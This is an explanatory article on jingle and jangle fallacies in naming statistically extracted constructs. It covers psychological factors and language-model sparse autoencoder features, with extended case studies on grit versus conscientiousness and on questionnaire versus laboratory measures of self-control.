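# Jingle and jangle fallacies in naming statistically extracted constructs

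## How extracted patterns get their names, and two errors that follow

The jingle fallacy is inferring that two things are the same because they have the same name, and the jangle fallacy is inferring that two things differ because they have different names. In *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities*, Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024) trace "jingle" to page 14 of Edward Thorndike's 1904 textbook on mental and social measurement, and "jangle" to page 64 of Truman Kelley's *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927), where the example was "intelligence" and "achievement".

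Psychologists are prone to both errors because they cannot directly observe much of what they study. A construct is an attribute, such as conscientiousness, that researchers infer from measures. The usual measure is a scale, a set of questionnaire items whose answers researchers combine into one score. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, cite a count of more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures in the American Psychological Association's test database, most of them seldom used. With that many names, researchers will sometimes use the same name for different constructs or different names for the same one.

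In the 2020s the same problem arose in the study of neural networks, where researchers extract thousands of patterns from inside a language model and then have to name them. The mathematics differs from that used in psychology, but in both fields the computation produces patterns without names, and a person or another model supplies the names.

### Naming a factor

Factor analysis usually starts from people's answers. Suppose several hundred people rate how well three statements describe them: "I am the life of the party", "I talk to a lot of different people at parties" and "I start conversations". A correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together, where 0 means no such relation. In this invented example, the correlations are .56 between the first and second statements, .48 between the first and third, and .42 between the second and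 third.

One unseen variable, called a factor, may account for all three correlations. An item's loading is the strength of its relation to the factor. If the factor is the only thing two items have in common, their correlation equals the product of their loadings. That gives three equations with three unknowns, and loadings of .80, .70 and .60 solve them: .80 × .70 = .56, .80 × .60 = .48 and .70 × .60 = .42.

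Replacing three correlations with three loadings doesn't reduce the number of figures, but with longer questionnaires the reduction can be large. Fifty items have 1,225 correlations, which five factors summarise in 250 loadings. Suppose the questionnaire above also contained three statements about tidiness, and the answers to these correlated with one another but hardly at all with the party items. A single factor could no longer reproduce the table, so the analysis would need a second column of loadings. No set of loadings fits real answers exactly, so the program finds the set that comes closest.

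The result depends partly on how many factors the researcher keeps, and the usual criteria for deciding this do not always agree. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, analysed a 50-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits and found that their criteria tied between five and six factors; a tie rule kept five. With two or more factors, the result also depends on rotation. Rotating the factors, like turning the grid on a map, produces endless other sets of loadings that fit the table equally well. Researchers usually pick the rotation in which each item loads highly on one factor and close to zero on the rest, because it is the easiest to read.

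The output contains only numbers, so the researcher has to name each factor. To do this, the researcher sorts the items by loading, reads the ones at the top and writes down what they seem to have in common. The three items above could equally be labelled "extraversion", "sociability" or "liking for company", and the loadings would be the same. But the label affects what readers expect the score to measure. Psychologists also use "extraversion" to cover assertiveness and high energy, and none of the three statements is about either.

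Sometimes it is hard to name a factor from its top items. Yanitski and Westbury factored the similarities in meaning among their 50 items instead of the correlations among answers, and two of their five factors blended most of the Extraversion items with five of the Agreeableness items. Their software can propose a name using embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents the meaning of a text. It compares the embeddings of a factor's items with those of candidate construct names, which someone has to supply.

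### Naming a feature

When a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or word fragment. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a layer of a very small model with 512 artificial neurons, each producing one activation at each point in the text. They learned little from examining neurons individually. One neuron, for example, responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. This may be because the network represents more patterns than it has neurons, by giving each pattern its own combination of neurons.

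A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It rewrites each list of activations, x, as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, a fixed list of 512 numbers. Each f is the strength of that direction at this point in the text and is never negative, and b is a constant offset. The first half of the autoencoder computes the strengths from the activations. The second half rebuilds the activations by multiplying each direction by its strength and adding the results to b. Training adjusts both halves to keep down both the squared difference between the rebuilt and original activations and the sum of the strengths. The penalty on the sum pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few directions are used at any one point in the text. A feature is one direction from this dictionary, together with its strength on each piece of text.

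Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion lists of activations, producing dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and concentrated on one with 4,096. Researchers choose the dictionary's size, just as they choose the number of factors in a questionnaire study. But factor analysis reduces many items to a few factors, while the autoencoder expands 512 neurons into thousands of features, nearly all of them inactive at any moment.

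However, researchers name features the same way. A researcher sorts passages of text by how strongly the feature is active in them and reads the top of the list. If the top passages are all apologies, the researcher names the feature "apology", although "regret", "politeness" or "the word *sorry*" might fit just as well. A hundred thousand features are too many to label by hand, so researchers often have a language model write the labels from the same passages, and score each label by how well it predicts where the feature is active.

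Bricken and colleagues hold that a description of a feature should fit more than the feature's strongest examples. It should hold across varied text, including text written to test it, and it should match how the feature affects the rest of the network when its strength changes. Questionnaire researchers cannot make that last check, because nobody can increase a factor inside a respondent and observe the effect.

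### Jingle and jangle

Any two measures, factors or features fall into one of four cases, depending on whether they have the same label and whether they reflect the same construct.

| | Same construct | Different constructs |
|---|---|---|
| **Same label** | The labels are accurate. Two scales named "extraversion" both measure extraversion. | Inferring sameness from the label is the jingle fallacy. Two tests named "reading comprehension" draw on different skills. |
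| **Different labels** | Inferring a difference from the labels is the jangle fallacy. An "intelligence" test and an "achievement" test measure one ability. | The labels are accurate. One scale measures extraversion and another measures tidiness. |

A pair can fall in the upper right cell without anyone having reasoned badly. Hanfstingl and colleagues define the fallacy as giving distinct phenomena the same label. Gardiner, in *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle*, defines it as the assumption someone draws from the name, which is more useful. Under that definition, a teacher who uses two tests called "reading comprehension" commits no fallacy if she knows they make different demands, but a reviewer who averages their results because they share a title does commit one.

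*The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* (2024) gives a real example of the fallacy in two widely used tests, one from the Wechsler Individual Achievement Test and one from the Nelson-Denny Reading Test. In two earlier studies by the same researchers, scores on the two tests correlated only .21 and .15. All the readers had average skill or better, and a narrow range of ability tends to lower correlations, so the tests may agree more closely in the general population. For research on skilled readers, however, they are poor substitutes for each other. Wulff and Mata give an example from personality research, where "orderliness" labels both a measure with the item "I do unexpected things" and one with the item "I can never find anything".

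*Old Wine in a New Bottle* (Güss and Powell, 2026) examines a possible jangle fallacy in the many pairs of terms that psychologists have coined for two kinds of thinking, one fast and effortless, the other slow and deliberate. Güss and Powell compared the terms by reading the literature, by a thought experiment and with a language model, and concluded that researchers were describing much the same thing throughout. Their evidence shows that the theories describe thinking in similar ways, but not that the same pair of mental processes underlies all of them.

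The same term can be involved in both errors. *A Conceptual Framework to Integrate Research Programs on Self-Regulation in Education* (2026) reports that measures of academic self-concept and of self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to do a task) are so closely related that data cannot separate them, which suggests jangle. It also reports that data can separate two measures of self-efficacy, one academic and one about tests, which suggests jingle. The paper names grit as another candidate for jangle.

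Jangle receives more attention than jingle. *Beyond redundancy* (2026) attributes this to convenience, since standard statistics can show that two scales overlap, whereas a jingle is harder to notice because everyone already accepts the word. The same article warns that researchers who look only for duplicates will discard some real distinctions as redundant.

Authors also mix up the two terms. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) examine attempts to measure social concepts such as bias by computing on text. Under the heading "The Jangle Fallacy in Practice", they mainly worry that two papers may both report a measure of "bias" while tracking different mixtures of things. That is jingle, because one label is applied to different variables. Elsewhere they describe near-identical formulas used as measures of distinct concepts, which would have been the right place for the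 term "jangle".

### What a name does not show

Jingle and jangle fallacies each involve two things. A separate mistake can be made with a single factor, which is to believe that it must correspond to something real, or that it explains behaviour, because it has a name. For example, someone's tidy desk might be explained by her high orderliness, when the evidence for her orderliness is that she agreed with a statement about tidy desks. Uher, Arnulf and colleagues (2025), in *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)*, connect this kind of circular reasoning to the habit of taking constructs from everyday language and defining them by naming them.

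A factor shows that certain answers go together, which can happen for more than one reason. *What are we really measuring?* (2026) argues that factors reflect shared vocabulary as much as shared psychology. The studies that Yanitski and Westbury review partly support this. In surveys about working life, early measures of similarity in wording accounted for 47 to 79 per cent of the variation in how strongly pairs of items correlated. The same methods predicted almost nothing about a five-factor personality inventory, though newer language models have since recovered much of the structure of such inventories. In a Japanese study of 145 psychiatric symptoms, however, insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in people's answers but not in the wording of the items, plausibly because the complaints have bodily causes in common. A researcher could label that factor "somatic distress" without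 knowing which causes the complaints share, or whether they share any.

The question is open for features too. Bricken and colleagues decline to say whether a model is in some deep sense made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They do report similar features in different models, which they take as a sign that features have some existence beyond a single network. Such recurrence is decent evidence for the pattern, but it doesn't show what the pattern should be called.

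### Comparing two measures

To find out whether two measures reflect one construct, researchers need evidence other than the labels, and most begin with the correlation between the scores. The raw figure is usually too low. Every measure contains some random error, from careless answers to passing moods, and error in either measure weakens the correlation. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that is not error. The corrected correlation uses reliability to estimate how strongly the two would correlate if neither contained any:

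corrected correlation = r / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Two scales that each have a reliability of .80 could measure exactly the same construct and still correlate only .80, the square root of .80 × .80. If they correlate .60, the correction for measurement error divides .60 by .80, which gives .75. The correction is accurate only if the reliabilities are. If both reliabilities were .60, the same raw correlation would be corrected to 1.00, and the scales would appear to measure the same construct rather than related ones. Measurement error is unlikely to explain the low correlation between the two reading tests, because with reliabilities of .80, a correlation of .21 rises only to .26.

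Two standard checks use correlations. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct, preferably ones that use a different method. It has discriminant validity if it is distinct from measures of other constructs. A weak correlation between two scales with the same name suggests a jingle, and a very strong correlation between two scales with different names suggests a jangle.

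These checks are often missing. Li and colleagues coded 17 influential papers that measure social concepts from text and found that one fully established convergent validity and none fully established discriminant validity. They coded only what the papers reported and did not use a second, independent set of coders.

A corrected correlation of .75 is awkward, too high for two unrelated constructs and too low for one. Researchers then often turn to incremental validity, which is what a measure adds to the prediction of an outcome once an older measure is taken into account. For two measures that correlate r₁ and r₂ with the outcome and r₁₂ with each other, the share of the outcome's variation that they predict together is:

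R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Suppose the older scale correlates .40 with school grades, the newer one .35, and the two scales .60 with each other. On its own, the older scale predicts 16 per cent of the variation in grades, and the newer one about 12 per cent. Together they predict 17.9 per cent, so the newer scale adds just under two percentage points.

Even a gain of two percentage points is weak evidence that two scales measure different constructs. Two interchangeable scales for a single construct, each with a reliability of .80, might correlate .80 with each other and .40 with grades. By the formula, the pair explains 17.8 per cent of the variance in grades, compared with 16 per cent for either scale alone. The second scale adds almost two points despite being a duplicate, because averaging two noisy measures cancels some of the noise. A small increment therefore does not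 rebut a charge of jangle unless the analysis also allows for measurement error.

The choice of older measure also matters. Li and colleagues built a score for gratitude in short online comments and compared it with variables for the length, style and topic of each comment. The topic variables alone accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in the score. The score may fail to discriminate gratitude from topic, or the topic variables may partly measure gratitude themselves, since they are derived from the words in the comment, which can include "thanks".

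Factors and features also call for a way to compare lists of numbers. Cosine similarity treats each list as an arrow and measures how far two arrows point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

The result is 1 for arrows pointing the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and -1 for arrows pointing opposite ways, whatever their lengths. When comparing two features, a and b are their directions in the dictionary. When comparing two factors, a and b are their columns of loadings on the same items, and psychologists call the result the congruence coefficient. Yanitski and Westbury used it to compare their factors, which came from wording alone, with factors from the answers of 874,434 people. Congruence ranged from .52 for Agreeableness to .92 for Openness.

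High congruence can hide differences between factors. Loadings of .80, .70 and .60 on three items and loadings of .60, .70 and .80 on the same items have a congruence of .97, even though the item that matters most to one factor matters least to the other. Congruence is high whenever all the loadings are positive and of similar size, even if their order differs. In the Japanese symptom study, the broad factor on which every item loaded also reached .97 between wording and answers, and that value may be high partly for this reason.

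The embeddings of unrelated sentences also have cosine similarities well above 0. In Yanitski and Westbury's data, the average was .57 for pairs of items about different traits and .58 for pairs that described opposite ends of the same trait, so cosine similarity barely distinguished the two kinds of pairs.

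## Grit and conscientiousness

Conscientiousness, one of the Big Five personality traits, is the tendency to be organised, hard-working and reliable. Psychologists have long used it to predict how well people do at school. Grit is a much newer term. Duckworth, Peterson and colleagues (2007), in *Grit*, defined it as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. Psychologists have argued ever since about whether grit is conscientiousness under another name.

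According to NPR, Angela Duckworth chose the word "grit" in the mid-2000s, while working on her dissertation, to cover the measures of self-control, persistence and conscientiousness that she was finding to be powerful predictors of success. So the label originally included conscientiousness, but the 2007 paper presented grit as a trait in its own right. On average, grit accounted for 4 per cent of the variation in success, which corresponds to a correlation of about .20. The studies measured success as educational attainment in two groups of adults (1,545 and 690 people), grades among 138 Ivy League undergraduates, retention in two classes of West Point cadets (1,218 and 1,308), and final ranking in the National Spelling Bee.

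Grit questionnaires measure two facets, which are narrower parts of the trait with their own scores. Perseverance of effort has items such as "I am a hard worker". Consistency of interest has items such as "New projects sometimes distract me from previous ones", where agreeing lowers the score. Researchers often average the two scores into a single grit score.

Duckworth gives grit a separate name because it is meant to be stamina over years, whereas most accounts of conscientiousness emphasise working hard or resisting temptation in the present. The Association for Psychological Science's *True Grit* compares gritty people to the tortoise in the fable and says that less gritty people nap halfway or run off after a new passion. Psychologists of the early twentieth century measured persistence by how long people could hold out an arm or work at unsolvable anagrams, but it isn't obvious that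 persisting for minutes draws on the same trait as persisting for a decade.

Whether grit differs from conscientiousness soon mattered outside psychology. Education Next's *Much Ado About Grit* explains that American states were considering whether to include factors such as grit in their definition of a successful school. If grit is only a new name for conscientiousness, the older research on conscientiousness already applies to it, including any findings on how much schools can change the trait.

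### How strongly the two overlap

*Much ado about grit* (Credé, Tynan and Harms, 2017) pooled 584 effect sizes from 88 independent samples totaling 66,807 people. Individual studies had reported correlations between grit and conscientiousness from .40 to .77. After combining the studies and correcting for measurement error, Credé and colleagues found a correlation of .84. Grit's correlation with cognitive ability was only .05, so grit scales don't correlate with every desirable quality.

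Squaring the correlation of .84 gives .71, so error-free measures of grit and conscientiousness would share about 71 per cent of their variation. Lechner, Danner and Rammstedt (2019), in *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale*, describe correlations of this size as approaching 1.00. That overstates the overlap in the critics' favour, because 29 per cent is a lot to leave unexplained after measurement error is removed.

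The .84 also averages over studies that measured conscientiousness differently. Some used two items and others nine or more, and the longer scales do not all cover the same content. Schmidt, Lechner and Danner (2020), in *New wine in an old bottle*, point out that the meta-analysis did not control for these differences.

Analyzing the items from both questionnaires together can show whether they group by questionnaire, which researchers take for granted when they correlate total scores. Ponnock, Muenks and colleagues (2020) did this with a diverse sample of adolescents in *Grit and Conscientiousness: Another Jangle Fallacy*. The factor structures of the two scales overlapped strongly, and the researchers concluded that grit and conscientiousness are not unique constructs.

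Rimfeld, Kovas and colleagues (2016) provided a third kind of evidence by comparing identical with non-identical twins in a large British sample. If identical twins resemble each other more on a trait, researchers attribute the difference to genes. By comparing one twin's grit with the other twin's conscientiousness, they can also estimate the genetic correlation, which is the extent to which the same genetic influences affect both traits. Lechner and colleagues report that the genetic correlation between perseverance and conscientiousness was .86, although the observed correlation was only .53.

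The genetic correlation of .86 is weaker evidence against grit than it looks. Jarrett (2016), in *Twin study raises doubts about the relevance of "grit"*, reports that genes explained about a third of the differences in grit, so the genetic correlation concerns only that third. If conscientiousness were equally heritable, shared genes would contribute about .29 to the observed correlation (one third of .86), and experiences particular to each twin could still affect the two traits differently. Grit also overlaps genetically with other traits. Lechner and colleagues cite another study in which grit loaded on a highly heritable factor together with a liking for mastering tasks and a "need for cognition", the enjoyment of thinking, and few people would call all of these one trait.

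### Comparing the facets

Conscientiousness also has facets, and much of the dispute depends on which of them a study measured. In an earlier study, Schmidt's group gave 413 German secondary school students and 530 adults the NEO-PI-R, a long questionnaire whose conscientiousness scale has six facets. Schmidt and colleagues recount that grit shared nearly 90 per cent of its error-free variation with conscientiousness. This is more than the meta-analysis implies, partly because the statistical model could relate grit to several components of conscientiousness at once, while a single correlation relates it only to the total score. Perseverance shared 95 per cent with general conscientiousness and its hard-working component, industriousness. Consistency shared 53 per cent with them and was also linked to self-discipline.

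For the 2020 study, Schmidt and colleagues recruited just over 1,200 German adults from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender and education. The participants answered six grit items and twelve items from the Big Five Inventory-2, which divides conscientiousness into Productiveness (working hard and finishing things), Responsibility (being dependable) and Organization (liking order). The model removed measurement error and also the habit of agreeing with any statement whatever its content. These are the resulting correlations:

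| | Productiveness | Responsibility | Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perseverance of effort** | .94 | .80 | .52 |
| **Consistency of interest** | .73 | .81 | .41 |
| **Productiveness** | | .91 | .71 |
| **Responsibility** | | | .71 |

Perseverance and Productiveness share 88 per cent of their variation, which is unsurprising because their items are worded so similarly. The perseverance items include "I am a hard worker", and the Productiveness items include "I am someone who is persistent, works until the task is finished". Consistency of interest is closest to Responsibility, with which it shares 66 per cent. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that perseverance is almost indistinguishable from Productiveness and did not dispute that this was a jangle fallacy. They thought consistency of interest captures something that the three established facets miss.

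The researchers had decided to treat two facets as indistinguishable if they correlated at .95 or above. Perseverance and Productiveness correlated at .94, so they narrowly counted as distinct. When the researchers removed what the other facets shared with Organization, the correlation was .95, and the two no longer counted as distinct.

The corrected correlation is less precise than it looks. The perseverance score rested on three items with a reliability of .57, and the reliability of Productiveness was .73. With these reliabilities, the correction formula implies that the uncorrected scores correlated only about .61. If the true reliability of perseverance were .65, the corrected correlation would be .88, and the two facets would look clearly distinguishable. Still, the earlier study found much the same overlap with a different conscientiousness questionnaire and a longer perseverance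 scale.

If two measures reflect one construct, they should also have the same correlations with everything else once measurement error is removed. Perseverance and Productiveness have similar correlations with income (.22 and .17, respectively), life satisfaction (.30 and .25) and health (.29 and .21). They differ more on education (.12 and -.01) and a test of general knowledge (.12 and -.08). These gaps are the best evidence in the data that the two facets aren't identical, but the correlations are small and a more representative sample could easily shift them.

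### The case for keeping the name

Defences of grit usually start from a finding in Credé and colleagues' own meta-analysis. Perseverance still predicted academic performance after they controlled for conscientiousness, with a weight of .25. Among equally conscientious students, those one standard deviation higher in perseverance did about a quarter of a standard deviation better. The weights for consistency of interest (-.05) and overall grit (-.02) were too small to distinguish from zero. In a 2016 Iowa State University press release, Credé acknowledged that there may be some value in separating the two facets, and that perseverance may hold promise for research and interventions.

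The weight of .25 shows that perseverance differs from the average of the traits a conscientiousness scale covers, but not that it differs from every one of them. Suppose that hard work correlates .30 with grades, tidiness correlates .10 with grades, and the two traits correlate .50. A conscientiousness score that averages the two traits correlates .23 with grades and explains 5.3 per cent of the variation in them. Adding an exact duplicate of the hard-work measure as a second predictor, named "perseverance", raises this to 9.3 per cent. The duplicate adds four percentage points because it gives hard work more weight than the average did. The gain doesn't depend on measurement error.

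Schmidt and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in the earlier literature. Most studies had measured conscientiousness as a whole, so effects attributed to perseverance may have been due to Productiveness. Settling this would require testing whether perseverance predicts grades after controlling for Productiveness. The main 2020 analysis instead controls for Organization, the facet least like grit, and finds that perseverance is still related to income, education, life satisfaction and health. These relationships would also be expected if grit were Productiveness under another name.

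Lechner and colleagues make a better argument for grit, though they accept that it hardly differs from some established facets of conscientiousness. They object to critics testing grit by controlling for conscientiousness. If grit is part of conscientiousness, this removes much of grit itself, so finding that the remainder predicts little isn't evidence that grit is useless. One could use the same procedure to show that tidiness or dependability adds little. They recommend first measuring what grit predicts by itself, then modelling conscientiousness as a hierarchy, with grit as one facet below the general trait.

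Lechner and colleagues applied both steps to 2,246 employed German adults who had answered a five-item grit scale, mostly about perseverance. After they controlled for cognitive ability and social background, grit was associated with income, job prestige, job satisfaction, and signs of engagement such as overtime and further training. When they modelled grit as the part of a facet left after removing general conscientiousness, its links to career success largely remained, but some of its links to engagement disappeared. A short scale with those properties could be useful to an employer or a school, whatever it is called.

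Results from other workplaces are uneven. Lechner and colleagues cite a study in which grit predicted which sales representatives would still be in their jobs six months later, even after controlling for the Big Five. In a large Japanese sample, grit was associated with engagement at work after controlling for conscientiousness, but not with income. In a small group of Romanian workers, the only outcome related to grit after controlling for the Big Five was helpful behaviour beyond the job description. Jarrett reports that in the twin study, personality as a whole was related to about 6 per cent of the variation in school exam results at age 16, and grit to only 0.5 per cent.

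Some of this unevenness probably comes from how conscientiousness is measured. Personality researchers who compared seven major questionnaires found six components of conscientiousness: industriousness, order, self-control, responsibility, traditionalism and virtue. Questionnaires sample these in different proportions. Grit has plenty to add when a study controls for a scale made up mostly of order items, but little when the study controls for industriousness. "Conscientiousness" therefore has its own jingle problem, because two studies that control for it may have controlled for different things.

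Advocates also say that grit is easier to change than a personality trait. Schmidt and colleagues mention a primary school programme that improved mathematics results two and a half years later, although the researchers did not test whether the children's grit had increased. But if perseverance and Productiveness are the same attribute, one can't be easier to change than the other. The new name may have led people to expect the same attribute to behave differently.

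Research published in 2026 has added little to the argument over whether grit differs from conscientiousness. Schammler, Persike and Weber (2026), in *Beyond standardized measures*, gave 41 German eleventh-graders a one-day training in grit and four related qualities, with 46 others as controls, and found no significant change in any of the five qualities. They did not measure conscientiousness, but their grit scale, which covered only perseverance, correlated .76 with their self-discipline scale, and they did not treat results for the two as independent evidence. Yang, Shu and Wang (2026), in *Associations of growth mindset, grit, and self-compassion with subjective vitality*, surveyed 1,500 Chinese undergraduates and found that grit was associated with enjoyment of physical education and the intention to exercise. Their model controlled for two other positive qualities but not for conscientiousness,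 so conscientiousness might explain the associations.

### What a correlation of .84 supports

Psychologists usually define the jangle fallacy in a way that assumes two labels refer either to one thing or to two separate things, which leaves out cases where one label names a part of what the other names. Tidiness is part of conscientiousness, but people can be tidy and idle, and it would be odd to call the word "tidiness" redundant because tidy people tend to be conscientious. A similar question arises with sparse autoencoders when a broad feature in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting.

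The correlations that Schmidt and colleagues published can be used to calculate how closely each facet of conscientiousness relates to the others. If each facet has equal weight, Organization correlates .73 with the other two facets combined, and Productiveness and Responsibility each correlate .88 with the other two. By the same calculation, the two grit facets combined correlate .80 with the three conscientiousness facets combined. Credé's .84 also lies between .73 and .88. Grit is therefore about as close to conscientiousness as the accepted facets are to one another, and the .84 alone supports the conclusion that grit is part of conscientiousness rather than a new name for the whole trait.

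Duckworth doesn't dispute that grit overlaps with conscientiousness. According to Schmidt and colleagues, the first grit paper already described grit as an achievement aspect of conscientiousness, and Lechner and colleagues place her among those who regard it as a facet. Her position holds up against the claim that the two are identical, but it is weaker against the narrower charge that conscientiousness already had a facet for this, called industriousness or Productiveness. The evidence for that charge is strong for perseverance of effort, which is best read as a second name for an existing facet. The .84 correlation alone couldn't have shown this, since it compares grit with the whole trait.

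Consistency of interest is harder to classify. It overlaps less than perseverance does with the established facets of conscientiousness, and it did not predict academic performance in the meta-analysis. The part of grit that predicts grades is therefore perseverance, which psychologists were already measuring as part of conscientiousness. In the German sample, however, consistency was related to education, income and health about as strongly as perseverance was, and more strongly to general knowledge. Schmidt and colleagues leave open whether consistency is a new facet of conscientiousness, an old one that current questionnaires neglect, or something outside the trait, such as the way people set goals.

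That raises the possibility of a jingle inside grit, with two attributes under one name. The facets correlate .80 in the German sample, which isn't low enough to prove this. Productiveness and Organization correlate .71, and psychologists still group both under conscientiousness. But Credé and colleagues found that the data did not confirm grit as a higher-order trait, and researchers who report such a trait often rely on a weak test. *Learning engagement and academic performance in Chinese higher education* (2026), for example, takes significant loadings of both facets on an overall grit factor as support for a single construct. Two facets have only one correlation between them, which isn't enough to determine two loadings. A correlation of .80 could come from loadings of 1.00 and .80, of .89 and .90, or of infinitely many other pairs. Unless other variables in the model constrain the overall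 factor, any two facets with a clear positive correlation will seem to support it.

The combined grit score does the most harm when people apply a finding about one facet to the other. A teacher who reads that grit predicts grades might urge a pupil not to drop the violin for chess. But the evidence on grades is about working hard, and sticking to one interest did not improve the prediction. Reporting the two scores separately would prevent this mistake, but that is difficult with short scales. Yang and colleagues used the total partly because neither facet reached a reliability of .70.

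Duckworth's original distinction, stamina over years, remains largely untested because the items barely measure it. Someone can truthfully agree with "I am a hard worker" after one good month. Schmidt and colleagues suggest writing items that refer explicitly to long-term goals and following people over time. In one study that Lechner and colleagues cite, observers rated novice teachers' grit from their résumés. This came closer to Duckworth's definition because résumés record what people kept doing and for how long. The ratings predicted which teachers stayed through the school year, but college grades and admission test scores did not. Comparing such ratings with a full measure of Productiveness would show whether long-term stamina is separate from being hard-working.

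## Self-control in questionnaires and in laboratory tasks

Psychologists measure self-control by giving people questionnaires about themselves and by testing them at a computer. Both scores are called "self-control", but people who score high on the questionnaires do hardly any better than others on the tests. Treating the two scores as interchangeable because they share a name is the jingle fallacy.

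A typical questionnaire item is "I am good at resisting temptation", from the Brief Self-Control Scale. In *How is physical activity associated with health-related quality of life* (2026), Chinese adolescents rated seven such items from 1 ("not at all like me") to 5 ("very much like me"), and the average was their self-control score. A person answering such an item has to think back over many temptations and form a general impression.

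In the Stroop task, a colour word appears on a screen, and the person reports the colour of the letters while ignoring the word's meaning. Most people are slower when the word "blue" appears in red letters, because they read the word automatically. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave students a version in which each colour had its own key. The score was the average response time when word and colour conflicted, minus the average when they matched. Researchers take a small difference as a sign of good control.

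In the stop-signal task, the person presses one key for a square and another for a circle, but must not press either if a tone sounds, which happens on a quarter of the trials. The tone comes slightly later after each success and earlier after each failure, which lets researchers estimate how long the person needs to cancel a response. Delay of gratification tasks are closer to everyday temptation. A child can eat one marshmallow now or wait to get two, and an adult can choose between a dollar today and two dollars next week.

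Duckworth and Kern (2011), in *A meta-analysis of the convergent validity of self-control measures*, argue that all these measures can share one name because each involves a conflict between a response that serves a person's goals and one that is more gratifying or automatic. This description fits the marshmallow test well but the Stroop task less well, because reading the word "blue" is not tempting.

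Some researchers use both kinds of measure and distinguish them with an adjective. *Is individualism-collectivism associated with self-control?* (2018) uses the Brief Self-Control Scale for "trait/attitudinal self-control" and the Stroop task for "behavioral self-control". These labels suggest that both measure the same attribute, which researchers can test by checking how strongly the scores correlate.

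### How closely the measures agree

Duckworth and Kern pooled 282 samples containing 33,564 people, each of whom had completed at least two measures of self-control. They sorted the measures into four types: questionnaires that people fill in about themselves, questionnaires that a parent, teacher or other informant fills in about them, delay tasks, and executive function tasks. Executive function means deliberate control over attention and action, and this last group includes the Stroop and stop-signal tasks. The average correlations were:

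| | Self-report | Informant report | Executive function tasks | Delay tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-report** | .50 | .48 | .10 | .15 |
| **Informant report** | | .54 | .14 | .21 |
| **Executive function tasks** | | | .15 | .11 |
| **Delay tasks** | | | | .21 |

Two different self-report questionnaires correlate .50 on average, whereas a self-report questionnaire and an executive function task correlate .10, so they share 1 per cent of their variation. Self-reports correlate .48 with informant reports, which is good evidence for the questionnaires. Their agreement doesn't come only from each person's habits in answering questions, because informants see similar differences between people.

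Scores on the tasks correlate only weakly, even with one another. Two executive function tasks correlate at .15, only slightly more than a task and a questionnaire do. Pairs of delay tasks correlate at .21, but this figure is uncertain because it comes from four samples totaling 270 people.

Duckworth and Kern nevertheless concluded that self-control is a "coherent but multidimensional construct", partly because the overall average correlation was .27. That average describes neither the pairings that involve a task (.10 to .21) nor those that involve only questionnaires (.48 to .54), because it falls between the two ranges. The evidence for coherence comes almost entirely from the questionnaires. Even the questionnaires grouped under the name "self-control" differ in content, since some scales cover acting without thinking and others cover concentration or the love of excitement. Many researchers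 also treat questionnaire self-control as the same thing as conscientiousness, so the two names may be a case of the jangle fallacy as well.

Later research found an even weaker link. *Reported self-control is not meaningfully associated with inhibition-related executive function* (Saunders, Milyavskaya and colleagues, 2018) compared scores on the Self-Control Scale with performance on the Stroop task and the flanker task, in which people report the direction of an arrow while ignoring the symbols around it. Across five data sets with 2,641 people, the evidence favoured no relationship.

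*How do trait self-control constructs and discounting relate to each other* (2026) extends this to choices about delayed rewards, as part of a study of risk factors for cardiovascular disease. Discounting is how much less someone values a reward because it is delayed. Economists in particular tend to treat one form of it, an extra preference for immediate rewards, as a lack of self-control. The self-control questionnaires correlated moderately with one another, but only very weakly with the discounting measures. The discounting measures also correlated weakly with each other. According to the paper, they capture different aspects of people's preferences, which need not go together. An economist and a personality psychologist who each measured "self-control" in this sample would rank people in almost unrelated ways.

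### Fifty-nine measures in one sample

Duckworth and Kern had to combine studies in which different people took different measures. Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, instead gave 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires to the same 522 people, recruited online. "Self-regulation" here means the ability to control one's behaviour in pursuit of longer-term goals. The researchers deliberately included measures of other things, such as working memory and general personality. Without these, the study could have shown how the supposed self-control measures group, but not whether they are more closely related to each other than to measures of other things.

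The battery produced 129 scores from tasks and 64 from questionnaires. Scores of one kind could not predict scores of the other, so Eisenberg and colleagues ran a separate factor analysis for each. They kept 12 questionnaire factors and five task factors. These sets of factors are separate because the researchers analysed the scores separately, so the evidence that the two kinds of measure differ is the weak correlations between task and questionnaire scores.

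Most questionnaire factors resembled traits that psychologists already had names for, such as sensation seeking. One, labelled "Goal-Directedness", combined self-control with goal-setting, grit and attention to the future. Three of the five task factors instead reflected how quickly people process information, how cautious they are before responding, and how long they take to perceive a stimulus and move a hand. Another covered slower, more strategic thinking, and the last covered discounting alone.

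The time people took to stop a response loaded on the same factor as the time they took to perceive and move. Eisenberg and colleagues note that without those other timing scores, the stopping times would probably have formed their own factor, which researchers would have called "response inhibition". The choice of tasks can therefore determine what a factor is called. When the researchers clustered the scores, they left four small clusters of task scores unnamed because their contents were too ambiguous.

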